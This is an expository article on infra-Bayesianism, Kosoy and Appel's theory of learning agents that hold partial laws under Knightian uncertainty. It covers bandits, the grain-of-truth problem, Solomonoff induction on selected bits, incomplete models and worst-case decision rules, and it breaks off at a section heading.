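# Infra-Bayesianism: learning agents that know some laws of the world and stay in Knightian uncertainty about the rest

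## Learning agents and worlds too large to model

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn about a world it cannot fully describe, and act well in it. It departs from Bayesian learning, in which the agent starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world, assigns each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. An infra-Bayesian agent has weaker hypotheses. Each one specifies some regularity in the world and leaves the rest open, without assigning probabilities to it. The agent rates a plan by the worst result that the regularity allows.

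Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism as part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want). In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Kosoy said one reason for the theory was that anyone who hopes to prove an AI system aligned will have to deal with a world more complex than any model the system could hold. The founding text is a series of online posts from 2020, beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* by Kosoy and Appel, who writes as Diffractor. According to that post, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proof sketches and wrote everything up. The theory builds on imprecise probability, an older field that Kosoy knew only vaguely when she started. The two now recommend that newcomers read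 *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part introduction that Brittany Gelb began publishing in 2025, because the notation in the 2020 posts is obsolete.

### A bird and three levers

The theory takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and seeing what follows. Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* explains this vocabulary using the example of a bird in front of three levers. At each time step, the bird takes an action by stepping on one lever, then observes whether seeds fall from a feeder. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Levers 1, 2 and 3 yield seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively.

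Those three numbers define an *environment*, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after every history and action. In this environment the probabilities don't depend on the history, but in others they can. For example, a lever might work only if the bird did not use it last time. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or probabilities for it, after every history. "Always lever 3" is a policy. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. If the bird begins by tossing a fair coin to choose between levers 1 and 2, the history "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

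*Loss* is the number the agent wants to keep low. Here it is 0 for a step with seeds and 1 for a step without. To compare policies over an endless run, Gelb adds up the losses with weights that shrink over time:

total loss = (1 − γ) × (ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …)

where ℓₜ is the loss at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the first ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the weight, and with γ = 0.99 less than 10 per cent, so a γ close to 1 describes an agent with a long horizon. The loss depends only on what the agent does and sees, and one reader of Gelb's post objected that this probably leaves out most people, who go on caring about their children when blindfolded.

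A bird that knew the probabilities would always use lever 1, for an expected total loss of 0.1. The policy "always lever 3" has an expected total loss of 0.7. A policy's *regret* in an environment is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any policy achieves there, so "always lever 3" has a regret of 0.6 in this environment.

Now suppose the bird does not know which environment it is in. Its *hypothesis class* consists of two environments, the one above and a mirror image in which lever 3 yields seeds with probability 0.9 and lever 1 with probability 0.3. The bird could try levers 1 and 3 some number of times each and then stay with the better one. If the number of trials grows with the horizon, but more slowly, the chance of settling on the wrong lever goes to zero, and so does the share of the total loss that comes from the trials. This makes the class *learnable*, which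 means that some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret tending to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1.

A class of environments is not learnable when a mistake is irreversible. Gelb borrows an example from Marcus Hutter, a theorist of universal artificial intelligence, in which going left at the first step leads to no loss and going right leads to a loss of 1 at every step forever. If a class contains both this environment and its reverse, an agent that goes right with probability p at the first step has regret p in one and 1 − p in the other. Its regret is therefore at least 1/2 in at least one of them, however long the horizon.

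A Bayesian agent adds a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence. Suppose the bird gives its two lever environments equal probability and then gets seeds from lever 1. Bayes's rule raises the probability of the first environment to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or three quarters. A Bayes-optimal policy minimizes expected loss, with each environment weighted by its prior probability. Gelb shows that if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member a positive probability, then the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. The probabilities must be positive because an environment with prior probability zero contributes nothing to the expected loss, so a Bayes-optimal policy may do arbitrarily badly in it.

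### If the truth is in the class

A learning problem is *realizable* when the true environment is in the hypothesis class, and a prior has a *grain of truth* when it gives that environment positive probability, however small. If a Bayesian agent's prior has a grain of truth, its probabilities for what will happen next, and for the whole future, converge to the true ones as observations accumulate. This theorem is usually called "merging of opinions". *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and Leonard Savage in 1954, and the first general mathematical result to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962.

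The technical condition for merging is absolute continuity, which requires that any event the agent gives probability zero really does have probability zero. A grain of truth, meaning a positive prior weight w on the true environment, is enough for that, because the agent's probability for any event is then at least w times the true probability. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient.

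Even when its condition holds, the theorem covers less than it seems to. It concerns the observations that the agent's own policy produces, so a bird that has settled on lever 1 may stay wrong about lever 3 forever. Accurate prediction also does not guarantee good action. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayes-optimal agent with a grain of truth can fail to act optimally even in the long run. Where a wrong step could do it serious, permanent harm, the agent avoids steps that are dangerous according to its prior, and so never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior. According to Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, the theorem read in the Bayesian way concerns only a forecaster's own certainty that her forecasts and another's will converge. Whether they do converge depends on whether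 the truth was among her hypotheses from the start.

When the true environment is not among a Bayesian agent's hypotheses, how well the agent predicts depends on luck. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that watches coin flips and assumes that they are independent and have a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After seeing h heads in N flips, the agent gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(N + 2) on the next flip (Laplace's rule of succession). If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do. Suppose instead that the flips come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. At the end of every block of heads, the agent gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3, and a run of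 tails twice as long follows. At the end of that run, the agent favours tails nearly as strongly, and a still longer run of heads follows. The forecast therefore never settles, and each period of error lasts longer than the one before.

Learning theory has results for nonrealizable problems, in which the aim is to do as well as the best available approximation. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy note that most of these results concern prediction from given data, and few cover reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions affect what it observes. The best result they found for a Bayesian that only observes, by Cosma Shalizi, assumes an ergodic environment, which is roughly one that settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy remarked on AXRP that the physical world will not settle in that sense until its heat death, after the interesting things have happened.

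### Why the truth is seldom there

Kosoy begins her argument that real agents face nonrealizable problems with their limited computing power. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent has available, but modeling the world exactly would take far more. A Bayesian agent nevertheless assigns probability one to the claim that one of its hypotheses is exactly right, so it has, in Kosoy's words, "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

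The world is even harder to model when it includes the agent. A perfect model of the world would then contain a perfect model of the agent, which would have to contain the model again. The agent doesn't have enough memory for this, and there is also a paradox, because an agent that is told what it is about to do may do the opposite. The same problem arises with other agents. If A is much more powerful than B, A may have B among its hypotheses, but usually A and B cannot each have the other.

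Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better in any one round by defecting, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. They consider a set of policies that cooperate until a fixed step or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The set also includes the version with no fixed step, which never defects first. If a Bayesian believes that her opponent uses a policy from this set, her own best policy is also in the set, so two such players can hold true beliefs about each other. This is no longer true if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because the best policy against the enlarged set lies outside it. A Bayesian agent typically has to be more powerful than the things it models.

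This obstacle is not logically necessary, though, and a substantial body of work looks for ways around it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the set. Players who draw their hypotheses from this set have a grain of truth about one another. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the probability that a program will output 1, even when the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle avoids paradox by answering at random in the critical cases. Suppose a program queries the oracle about which of its two outputs is likelier and then produces the other one. The oracle answers with a fair coin toss, so the program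 produces each output half the time and there is no contradiction.

No computer can run such an oracle. A program can approach it in the limit, but cannot determine how close it has come. In 2021 Kosoy criticised the earlier versions of this work as fragile, because the agents must agree in advance on the type of oracle and prior they use. The newer construction still depends on a fixed point that all the players know. So idealised agents that share a suitable oracle can model each other, and Kosoy's argument has to rest on limited computing power and the absence of such prior agreement. Those two conditions seem enough to support her argument for any agent that someone might build.

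A commenter on Gelb's post raised a different doubt, about whether a learner must be able to simulate a hypothesis to learn that it is true. Suppose a function assigns a number to every graph (a set of points, with lines connecting some of them). One hypothesis is that the number is the size of the largest clique, a group of points all connected to one another. The other is that it is the size of the largest independent set, a group with no connections between its points. Both are so hard to compute that no efficient learner can simulate either on large graphs. But a learner that can choose its questions can tell which is true by asking about a single graph of n points with every pair connected, where the largest clique has n points and the largest independent set has one. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must come from some feature of the whole hypothesis class, not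 from how hard its individual members are to compute.

Kosoy granted the point but called it mostly immaterial. She replied that, outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. She finds it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe. People build learning algorithms because they do not know most of what the algorithm should learn, so the class has to start out broad and mostly uninformative. Her reply is a judgement of plausibility, not a proof, but the clique example is also weaker than it looks. A learner that has identified the function still cannot work out the number for the next large graph, so an agent that has to act on such numbers gains little from knowing which function produces them.

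### Uncertainty without probabilities

An agent without a complete description of the world can still know part of one. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which can be given probabilities, from "unmeasurable" uncertainty, which can't. The second kind is now called *Knightian uncertainty*. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about something assigns it no probability, not even one held with little confidence. Daniel Ellsberg later made the idea famous with examples of urns whose contents are unknown.

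The mathematical tool for Knightian uncertainty is the *credal set*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley helped to establish in imprecise probability. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that the agent considers possible, without weighting any against another. If the agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads, p, is at most 1/4, its credal set contains one distribution for every p from 0 to 1/4. Here, "closed" means that the set includes its end points, and "convex" means that it includes all mixtures of its members. The values from 0 to 1/4 together with those from 3/4 to 1 would not form a credal set, because an even mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2, which is missing. Convexity is required because an agent that considers two distributions possible, and has no view on which is likelier, can hardly rule out that a toss of some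 other coin chose between them.

Since the agent has a range of values for p, it has a range of expected losses for a bet on the coin, and under infra-Bayesianism it judges the bet by the largest. Suppose the loss is 1 for a lost bet, 0 for a won bet, and 0.2 for declining to bet, however the coin lands.

| Option | Expected loss if p = 0 | Expected loss if p = 1/4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
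| Bet on tails | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bet on heads | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Decline | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The worst case can be calculated from the two end points of the interval. If an option has a loss of a on heads and b on tails, its expected loss is b + p(a − b), which is a straight line in p and so is highest at one end of the interval. For the same reason, making a set convex by adding mixtures of its distributions never changes the worst case. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst distribution in the set. The agent declines against Murphy, and its worst-case expected loss is 0.2.

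A Bayesian might reasonably call this timid. A uniform prior over the same interval gives heads a probability of 1/8, so betting on tails has an expected loss of 0.125, which is less than the loss from declining. Betting is the better choice if p is 0.1, but declining is better if p is 1/4. The infra-Bayesian gives up the gain at p = 0.1 in exchange for a limit on expected loss that holds for every p in the interval.

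Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised nearly this point with Kosoy, asking why an agent should keep the set when it could average over it and be a Bayesian again. Her answer went back to computation. Suppose someone tosses the coin repeatedly, and the chance of heads may change from toss to toss by any rule, even one that no computer could follow, as long as it never exceeds 1/4. One credal set of distributions over whole sequences covers every such rule. Averaging over the set gives a single distribution with a definite forecast for each toss, and the agent can use that distribution only if it is simple enough to compute. The distribution still keeps the chance of heads at or below 1/4, but it also commits the agent to many forecasts for which it has no grounds.

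An infra-Bayesian agent can assign ordinary probabilities to many hypotheses at once. Each hypothesis, which the later literature calls a law, assigns a credal set to every policy. Kosoy claims that if the world obeys one of these laws, the agent will learn this and exploit it, whatever the world does in the respects that the law leaves open. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematical encyclopedia, says that infradistributions, the theory's most general objects, extend credal sets in the way that credal sets extend single distributions. Kosoy and Appel needed this extension to update on evidence consistently.

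## A sequence in which only every second bit is predictable

In some infinite sequences of zeros and ones, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11 00 00. The odd-numbered bits are unrestricted. They may come from coin tosses, an adversary, or a rule that no computer could follow. After seeing a dozen pairs, a person will confidently predict the even bits and not try to predict the odd ones.

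Marcus Hutter asked in 2004 whether an idealised Bayesian predictor would do the same, and experts failed to answer the question for six years. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, point out that the question is relevant to practical tasks such as learning to read handwriting. A program learning this task receives an image, predicts the character, and is then given the correct answer. A fairly simple rule may connect images to characters even if no simple rule, or no computable one, determines which images appear. The images correspond to the odd bits and the characters to the even bits.

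### When every hypothesis must cover every bit

If a coin really has a fixed bias, the law of large numbers brings the forecast of Laplace's rule, (h + 1)/(N + 2), to that bias. On the blocks of doubling length the forecast keeps swinging instead:

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 6/9 = 2/3 | 8 tails |
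| 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 22/33 = 2/3 | 32 tails |

At the end of a block of 4^m heads, N = 2 × 4^m − 1 and h = (4^(m+1) − 1)/3, so the forecast for heads, (h + 1)/(N + 2), is exactly 2/3. At the ends of the blocks of tails, the forecast approaches 1/3 from above.

Laplace's rule does no better on the paired bits. If the odd bits are fair coin tosses, its forecast stays near one half at even positions too, because its hypotheses are all fixed biases, under which no bit depends on another.

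Adding the copying rule to the hypothesis class may not be enough. A complete hypothesis must also give probabilities for the odd bits, so suppose hypothesis C combines the copying rule with fair coin tosses for the odd bits. The other hypotheses are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, where Rₙ is the hypothesis that every bit is 1 except the second bit of pair n. The agent's prior gives C probability 1/2 and each Rₙ probability 1/2^(n+1). The actual sequence is all ones, so the copying rule always holds.

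Before the agent forecasts the second bit of pair n, it has seen n odd bits. C gave each of them a probability of only 1/2, so its weight has shrunk from 1/2 to 1/2^(n+1). Rₙ has predicted every bit correctly so far, so it keeps its original weight, which is also 1/2^(n+1). The later rivals have the same weight combined. The agent therefore gives Rₙ, and with it a break in the pattern, a probability of 1/3 at every pair, no matter how many pairs it has seen.

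C is right about every even bit, but it keeps losing weight because of its guesses about the odd bits. Its rivals gain weight on the odd bits, and that weight then supports a false forecast about an even bit. This prior is contrived, and adding the hypothesis "all ones" would fix this case. But if the odd bits can be anything, no list of complete hypotheses that an agent could work with will always include the true sequence.

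### What Solomonoff induction can do

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, is a Bayesian predictor with an enormous hypothesis class. It includes every computable probability distribution over sequences, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One way to define it is to imagine a universal computer that runs a program made of random bits and prints its output as it goes. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

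M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p whose output begins with x

where the sum leaves out any program that merely extends one already counted. After the history x, the predictor gives the next bit b a probability of M(xb)/M(x). If some computable distribution generates the sequence, these forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. No computer can calculate M exactly, however, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply if the odd bits are uncomputable.

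M also has a technical defect that matters here. Some programs print x and then stop or loop forever, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x), and the predictor assigns some probability to the sequence ending. Solomonoff preferred a normalised version, which divides by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x).

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised version learns the even bits. Their theorem covers any computable rule f that, after every history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f predicts infinitely often and is never wrong on the actual sequence, then the probability that the normalised predictor gives to the correct bit tends to one at the positions where f predicts, whatever the other bits are.

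The proof compares M(x) with m(x), the probability that a random program prints exactly x and then halts. Halting is an extra requirement, because the program must determine where x ends. Let x be a history after which f makes a prediction, b the correct next bit, and b′ the wrong one.

1. Take any program whose output begins with xb′, run it alongside f, and halt it at the first bit that contradicts f. That bit is b′, so the output is exactly xb′, and the program needed no extra instructions about where to stop. Hence M(xb′) is at most a constant times m(xb′).
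2. Flipping the last bit of a string changes the length of its shortest program by at most a constant, so m(xb′) is at most a constant times m(xb).
3. The normalised forecast for the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times m(xb)/M(xb).
4. Along every infinite sequence, the ratio m/M tends to zero.

The fourth step is a lemma by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, which the 2011 paper cites as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a published proof, but their own results make the lemma unnecessary here. Using a game in which two players gradually assign probability to strings, they show that the squares of the errors on the predicted bits have a finite sum, so the errors tend to zero.

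Without normalisation the result fails. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of paired bits on which the plain predictor's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to one. The predictor repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to no bit following, rather than to the wrong bit. The correct bit eventually stays more likely than the wrong one, so the plain version can still guess the even bits, though its stated confidence is wrong.

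Even the normalised version learns slowly. If a program of k bits computes an entire sequence, the predictor's errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, or about 7 plus a constant for a 10-bit program. The 2011 paper raised the possibility of a similar bound for patterns that fix only some of the bits, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that there is none. Their counterexample uses the pattern "every even bit is 0", and they note that repeated bits would also work. For some choices of the odd bits, the total error over the first N bits exceeds a multiple of log N/(log log N)² for infinitely many N, so it grows without limit, though very slowly. Their upper bound on the sum of squared errors is finite but exponential in the length of the program for the pattern, and they do not know whether a polynomial bound exists.

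### Noisy even bits

Suppose each even bit is 0 with probability 80 per cent, whatever came before it, and the odd bits are still arbitrary. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the predictor's forecast for the even bits converges to 80 per cent, and expected the question to need a different approach. Their proof relies on halting a program at the first bit that contradicts the rule, but with noise no single bit can contradict it.

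The question is still open for ordinary Solomonoff induction, but *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) answers it for a variant whose hypotheses are drawn from programs with access to a reflective oracle. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The variant's hypotheses can consult its predictor, ξ, which makes the proof quite short.

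The proof uses a hypothesis ν that gives the rule's 80 per cent at even positions and copies ξ's own forecast at odd positions. With the oracle, ν is one of the hypotheses that ξ averages over, so the total log-probability by which ν outperforms ξ is at most a constant that depends on the length of the rule's description. The two forecasts are identical at odd positions, so all of ν's advantage must come from the even positions. Since that advantage is bounded, ξ's forecasts at even positions converge to 80 per cent with probability one. In the contrived example above, C lost weight by guessing the odd bits, which ν avoids by using ξ's forecasts for them.

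This construction does not work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its forecasts are not computable and a hypothesis that copies them need not belong to its class. Kusum also covers rules that only bound a probability, such as "between 70 and 90 per cent", and shows that the forecasts approach the permitted interval.

These theorems show that complete hypotheses can capture an isolated regularity if the class contains every computable distribution and the agent can use an uncomputable average over it. This rules out the strongest argument for partial hypotheses, that complete ones cannot capture such a regularity. The deterministic case took six years to prove, and the noisy case has been solved only with an oracle that no computer can run. The theorems don't help a learner with a limited list of hypotheses, and the contrived prior above shows that such a learner can fail even when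 the copying rule is on its list.

### Hypotheses about the even bits alone

The contrived case becomes easy once the hypotheses leave the odd bits unconstrained. The prior stays the same, but C now requires only that each even bit copy the bit before it, and Rₙ only that every even bit be 1 except the one in pair n. The sequence of ones no longer lowers C's weight, which stays at 1/2 while each Rₙ is ruled out at pair n. At the tenth pair the agent gives a break in the pattern a probability of 1 in 1,026, compared with 1 in 3 with the original hypotheses.

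Bauwens and Kuznetsov show the same advantage for classification in general. Their relative of M takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. If a program of k bits computes the correct labels, this predictor's total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, whatever the inputs are. With ordinary M, the total error can grow without limit on some inputs, even when every label is 0. One of their examples is telling black-and-white films from colour films. A learner that predicts only the labels can learn this simple distinction without a realistic probability distribution over films, which would be extremely complex.

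This remedy requires someone to decide in advance which bits the learner should predict. A learner that has to discover which features of its observations are predictable needs hypotheses that can each describe some features and leave the rest open. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) provides these. An *incomplete model*, like a credal set, is a convex set of probability distributions, here over infinite sequences. The model for the paired bits contains every distribution under which each even-numbered bit is certain to equal the bit before it, including distributions whose odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule.

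After each history, a forecaster in this setting gives a single probability distribution over the whole future. Its error relative to a model is the distance from this forecast to the model's set, after the set has been updated on the history. Kosoy's main theorem is that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose error relative to every model containing the true distribution tends to zero with probability one. Several incomplete models can contain the true distribution at once, such as "even bits copy" and "every tenth bit is 0", and the forecast then converges to all of them, whereas two complete hypotheses that disagree can't both be true.

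For the paired bits, the theorem means that the probability of a match in the next pair tends to one, as does the probability of a match k pairs later, for any fixed k. This is weaker than merging of opinions, which covers the whole infinite future at once, but the theorem holds even when the odd bits come from an opponent who sees the forecasts and reacts to them.

Kosoy's proof treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market, a method adapted from earlier work on assigning probabilities to logical statements. Suppose the forecast gives the next pair a 70 per cent chance of matching. A gambler who believes the copying rule pays 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the pair matches, and gains 0.30 when it does. If the forecast were this low infinitely often, the gambler's winnings would grow without limit. But a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the forecaster can always find prices at which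 the gamblers together make no net profit. Since each gambler can lose only a limited budget, each can win only a limited amount, so the forecast can fall to 70 per cent only finitely many times. The same reasoning works for any incomplete model because its set of distributions is convex. Whenever a forecast lies outside a closed convex set, some bet has a positive expected gain under every distribution in the set.

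The theorem proves only that such a forecaster exists. It gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy deliberately sets aside how much computation the forecaster needs, so it isn't a practical alternative to Solomonoff induction. Kosoy also notes that an established method called "sleeping experts", which combines the advice of experts who may abstain, already handles the paired sequence if the task is to predict just the next bit. Incomplete models can express more than abstention. If the possible observations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a model can predict that the next one will be odd without predicting which odd number it will be. If they are 0, 1 and 2, it can set a lower bound of 0.1 on the probability of each. That bound holds for any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30 per cent of the time.

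### Counting the mistakes

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) replaces sets of distributions with sets of outcomes, which makes it possible to count mistakes. In each round the learner sees an instance x, which may be the whole history so far, and names a set of labels it considers possible. It then sees the actual label. A hypothesis h assigns to each instance x a set h(x) of allowed labels. In one of Kosoy's examples, the learner predicts the motion of a car without any assumptions about the driver. A car at rest may stay there or pull away, but even at full throttle its speed can increase only by a limited amount in the next moment.

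A prediction is correct if it includes the label that appears and no label that the true hypothesis excludes. Kosoy calls omitting the label that appears an *overconfidence* mistake and including an excluded label an *underconfidence* mistake. With paired bits, "0 or 1" is always correct at an odd position, but at an even position it is an underconfidence mistake because the rule allows only one bit there. A learner therefore cannot avoid mistakes by always predicting "0 or 1". It also cannot detect all of its mistakes, because if it predicts "0 or 1" and a 1 appears, it does not learn whether a 0 was possible.

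This missing feedback makes learning harder. Suppose a learner has 1,000 rules, one of which is true, and each rule predicts a single label in every round. If the learner follows the majority of the rules not yet refuted, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes. Now take 1,000 instances and 1,000 ambiguous hypotheses, where under hypothesis k the label of instance k must be 1 and every other label can be 0 or 1. If the learner answers "1" and a 0 appears, this refutes only one hypothesis. If it answers "0 or 1" and a 1 appears, this refutes nothing, even though the answer may have been a mistake. Kosoy shows that in the worst case even the best learner makes 999 mistakes here, and that no class of 1,000 hypotheses requires more.

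The main result for hypothesis classes in general is that only three rates are possible. Over N rounds, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes stays below a constant, grows like the square root of N up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to N. When every hypothesis allows exactly one label, only the first and last rates occur. A class with finitely many hypotheses always has a constant bound, so a learner whose finite list of hypotheses includes the copying rule makes a bounded number of mistakes on the paired bits, whatever the odd bits are.

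The result assumes that one hypothesis in the class holds for every label without exception. This theory therefore does not cover the noisy even bits, although the incomplete models of 2017 can describe them. Both papers concern learners that only predict. The laws of infra-Bayesianism extend the same kind of partial hypothesis to agents whose actions affect what they observe.

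## Learning that a stove burns: how a law is defined and learned

David Matolcsi explains the motivation for infra-Bayesianism with the example of a hot stove. People learn a few regularities, such as that touching a hot stove burns the hand, without having a probability distribution over everything the world might contain, down to its atoms. Once they know that the stove burns, they stop touching it, however unsure they remain about the rest of the universe.

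This is partly a claim about people. Matolcsi supports it by appealing to common experience, and it is hard to believe that anyone holds a complete probability distribution in their head. A Bayesian could answer that the theory describes an ideal reasoner, not how people think. The experimental evidence doesn't settle the question. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), cites Ellsberg's urns as a case in which people systematically depart from Bayesian decision theory. But the subjects in that experiment put prices on bets, so it provides some evidence about how people choose under uncertainty and very little about how they learn.

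Matolcsi also claims that, for a general model of a learning agent, it should be easy to prove that the agent learns a simple regularity in a world it otherwise doesn't understand. Proving this for Solomonoff induction and the copied bits took six years. This second claim would stand even if people learned quite differently, and it sets the requirement that infra-Bayesianism tries to meet.

### What a law says about the stove

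Suppose that in every round an agent either touches the stove or leaves it alone, and then observes whether it has a burn and whether it is raining. A burn adds 1 to the agent's loss, and rain adds 0.5. The agent's hypothesis is that touching the stove causes a burn with a probability between 0.9 and 1, and that leaving it alone never does. The hypothesis places no constraint on the rain.

Formally, a law is a function

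Λ: Π → □(A×O)^ω

where Π is the set of policies, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. (A×O)^ω is the set of infinite histories, and □ stands for "the credal sets over". The function takes in a policy and gives back the set of probability distributions over histories that the law considers possible if the agent follows that policy. It needs the policy as its input because a history records the agent's own actions as well as what the agent sees. One way to make a law is to start from a collection of environments, run the policy in each, gather the resulting distributions, and add their mixtures and limits.

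The stove law maps the policy "always touch" to the set of all distributions under which, after any history, the next touch burns with a probability between 0.9 and 1. This set is convex because a mixture's chance of a burn after a given history is a weighted average of the chances under the distributions being mixed, so it also lies between 0.9 and 1. The set includes distributions with permanent drought, with rain only on prime-numbered days, with weather that depends on whether the agent touched the stove the day before, and with weather that no computer could predict.

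Laws vary in how completely they describe the world. At one extreme, a law is a single environment, and each of its credal sets contains one distribution. At the other extreme, a law admits every environment and gives the agent no information.

The stove law has an especially simple form, because its constraints are the same in every round and depend only on the action in that round. Such a law is an *infra-bandit*, after the "one-armed bandits" of a casino, and a function from actions to credal sets of observations is enough to describe it:

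B: A → □O

Each observation combines burn or no burn with rain or no rain, so four are possible. B(touch) contains every distribution over these four in which a burn has probability at least 0.9. B(leave) contains every distribution over them in which a burn has probability zero.

A credal set can also constrain how the probabilities of outcomes relate to one another. In Matolcsi's example, action X produces observation 1 with a probability between 17 and 31 per cent, while action Y makes observations 2 and 3 equally likely but leaves the probability of observation 1 completely open. If observation 1 is a disaster, the agent should choose X, which caps the risk at 31 per cent. More complex laws have hidden states that carry over from one round to the next.

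### Murphy's side of the game

Since a law allows many distributions for each policy, it gives each policy many expected losses. The agent counts the highest:

E_Λ(π) = the maximum, over all distributions P in Λ(π), of the expected loss under P

Diffractor and Vanessa arrive at this rule by noting that the agent has no probabilities for the environments that remain possible, so any of them may be the real one, including the worst. The maximum always exists because a continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum. The proof section of an introduction to credal sets that accompanies Gelb's series shows that infinite histories form a compact space if two histories count as close when they first differ at a late step. With discounting, histories that are close in this sense have nearly the same loss, so loss is continuous.

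Murphy, the imagined opponent who picks the worst distribution, knows the agent's entire policy from the start, including how it would react to every history that might occur. He can therefore plan. He is free to do less than his worst today if this leads the agent into a costlier mistake next year. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, write the game out for infra-bandits, which they call robust bandits. The opponent first fixes the true law, which the agent does not know, and then every round has four steps:

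1. The agent picks an action.
2. The opponent picks a distribution from the credal set that the true law assigns to this action.
3. Chance draws an outcome from that distribution, and the agent sees it.
4. The agent receives the reward (or suffers the loss) that goes with its action and the outcome.

The opponent, Murphy, moves second and can respond to the action, so it is important to specify where the agent's randomness comes from. Suppose the agent has to guess which of two cups hides a coin, and a wrong guess means a loss of 1. If Murphy can place the coin after hearing the guess, each guess has a worst-case loss of 1. If the agent decides by tossing a fair coin, and Murphy has to place the hidden coin before the toss lands, the worst-case expected loss is 0.5. Kosoy points out that randomizing can therefore be strictly better than any fixed choice, which never happens when the agent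 has a single probability distribution. Gelb's series keeps policies deterministic and treats "toss the coin and do what it shows" as one more action, with the result of the toss as part of the observation. The tossed coin is then part of the world, so a law can describe it as fair, biased, or tampered with by something in the environment.

Calling Murphy an opponent can mislead. Kosoy describes Murphy as "just a mathematical representation of risk-aversion" towards the uncertainty that has no probabilities, whereas the opponent in a real game is a person or a program. People avoid a hot stove without imagining that the world is hostile, so the limited resemblance to human learning lies in the laws and not in Murphy.

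An early reader of the theory asked whether it has to use the worst case, or whether a best-case rule might work as well. Kosoy answered that the worst case gives the agent a guarantee. If the real environment satisfies the law, the agent's expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case figure. A best-case figure is only a lower bound on the expected loss, so the agent can't rely on it. Under another rule in the literature, the agent minimizes its largest possible regret. According to Kosoy, that rule reduces to the ordinary worst-case rule if hypotheses may depend on the loss function.

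For the stove law, the calculation takes only a few numbers:

| Action | Expected loss from burns | Expected loss from rain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the stove | 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

Murphy makes it rain every day whatever the agent does, so the rain adds 0.5 to both worst cases and doesn't affect which is better. The agent makes the right decision about the stove without any belief about the weather.

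### Regret when the rest of the world is open

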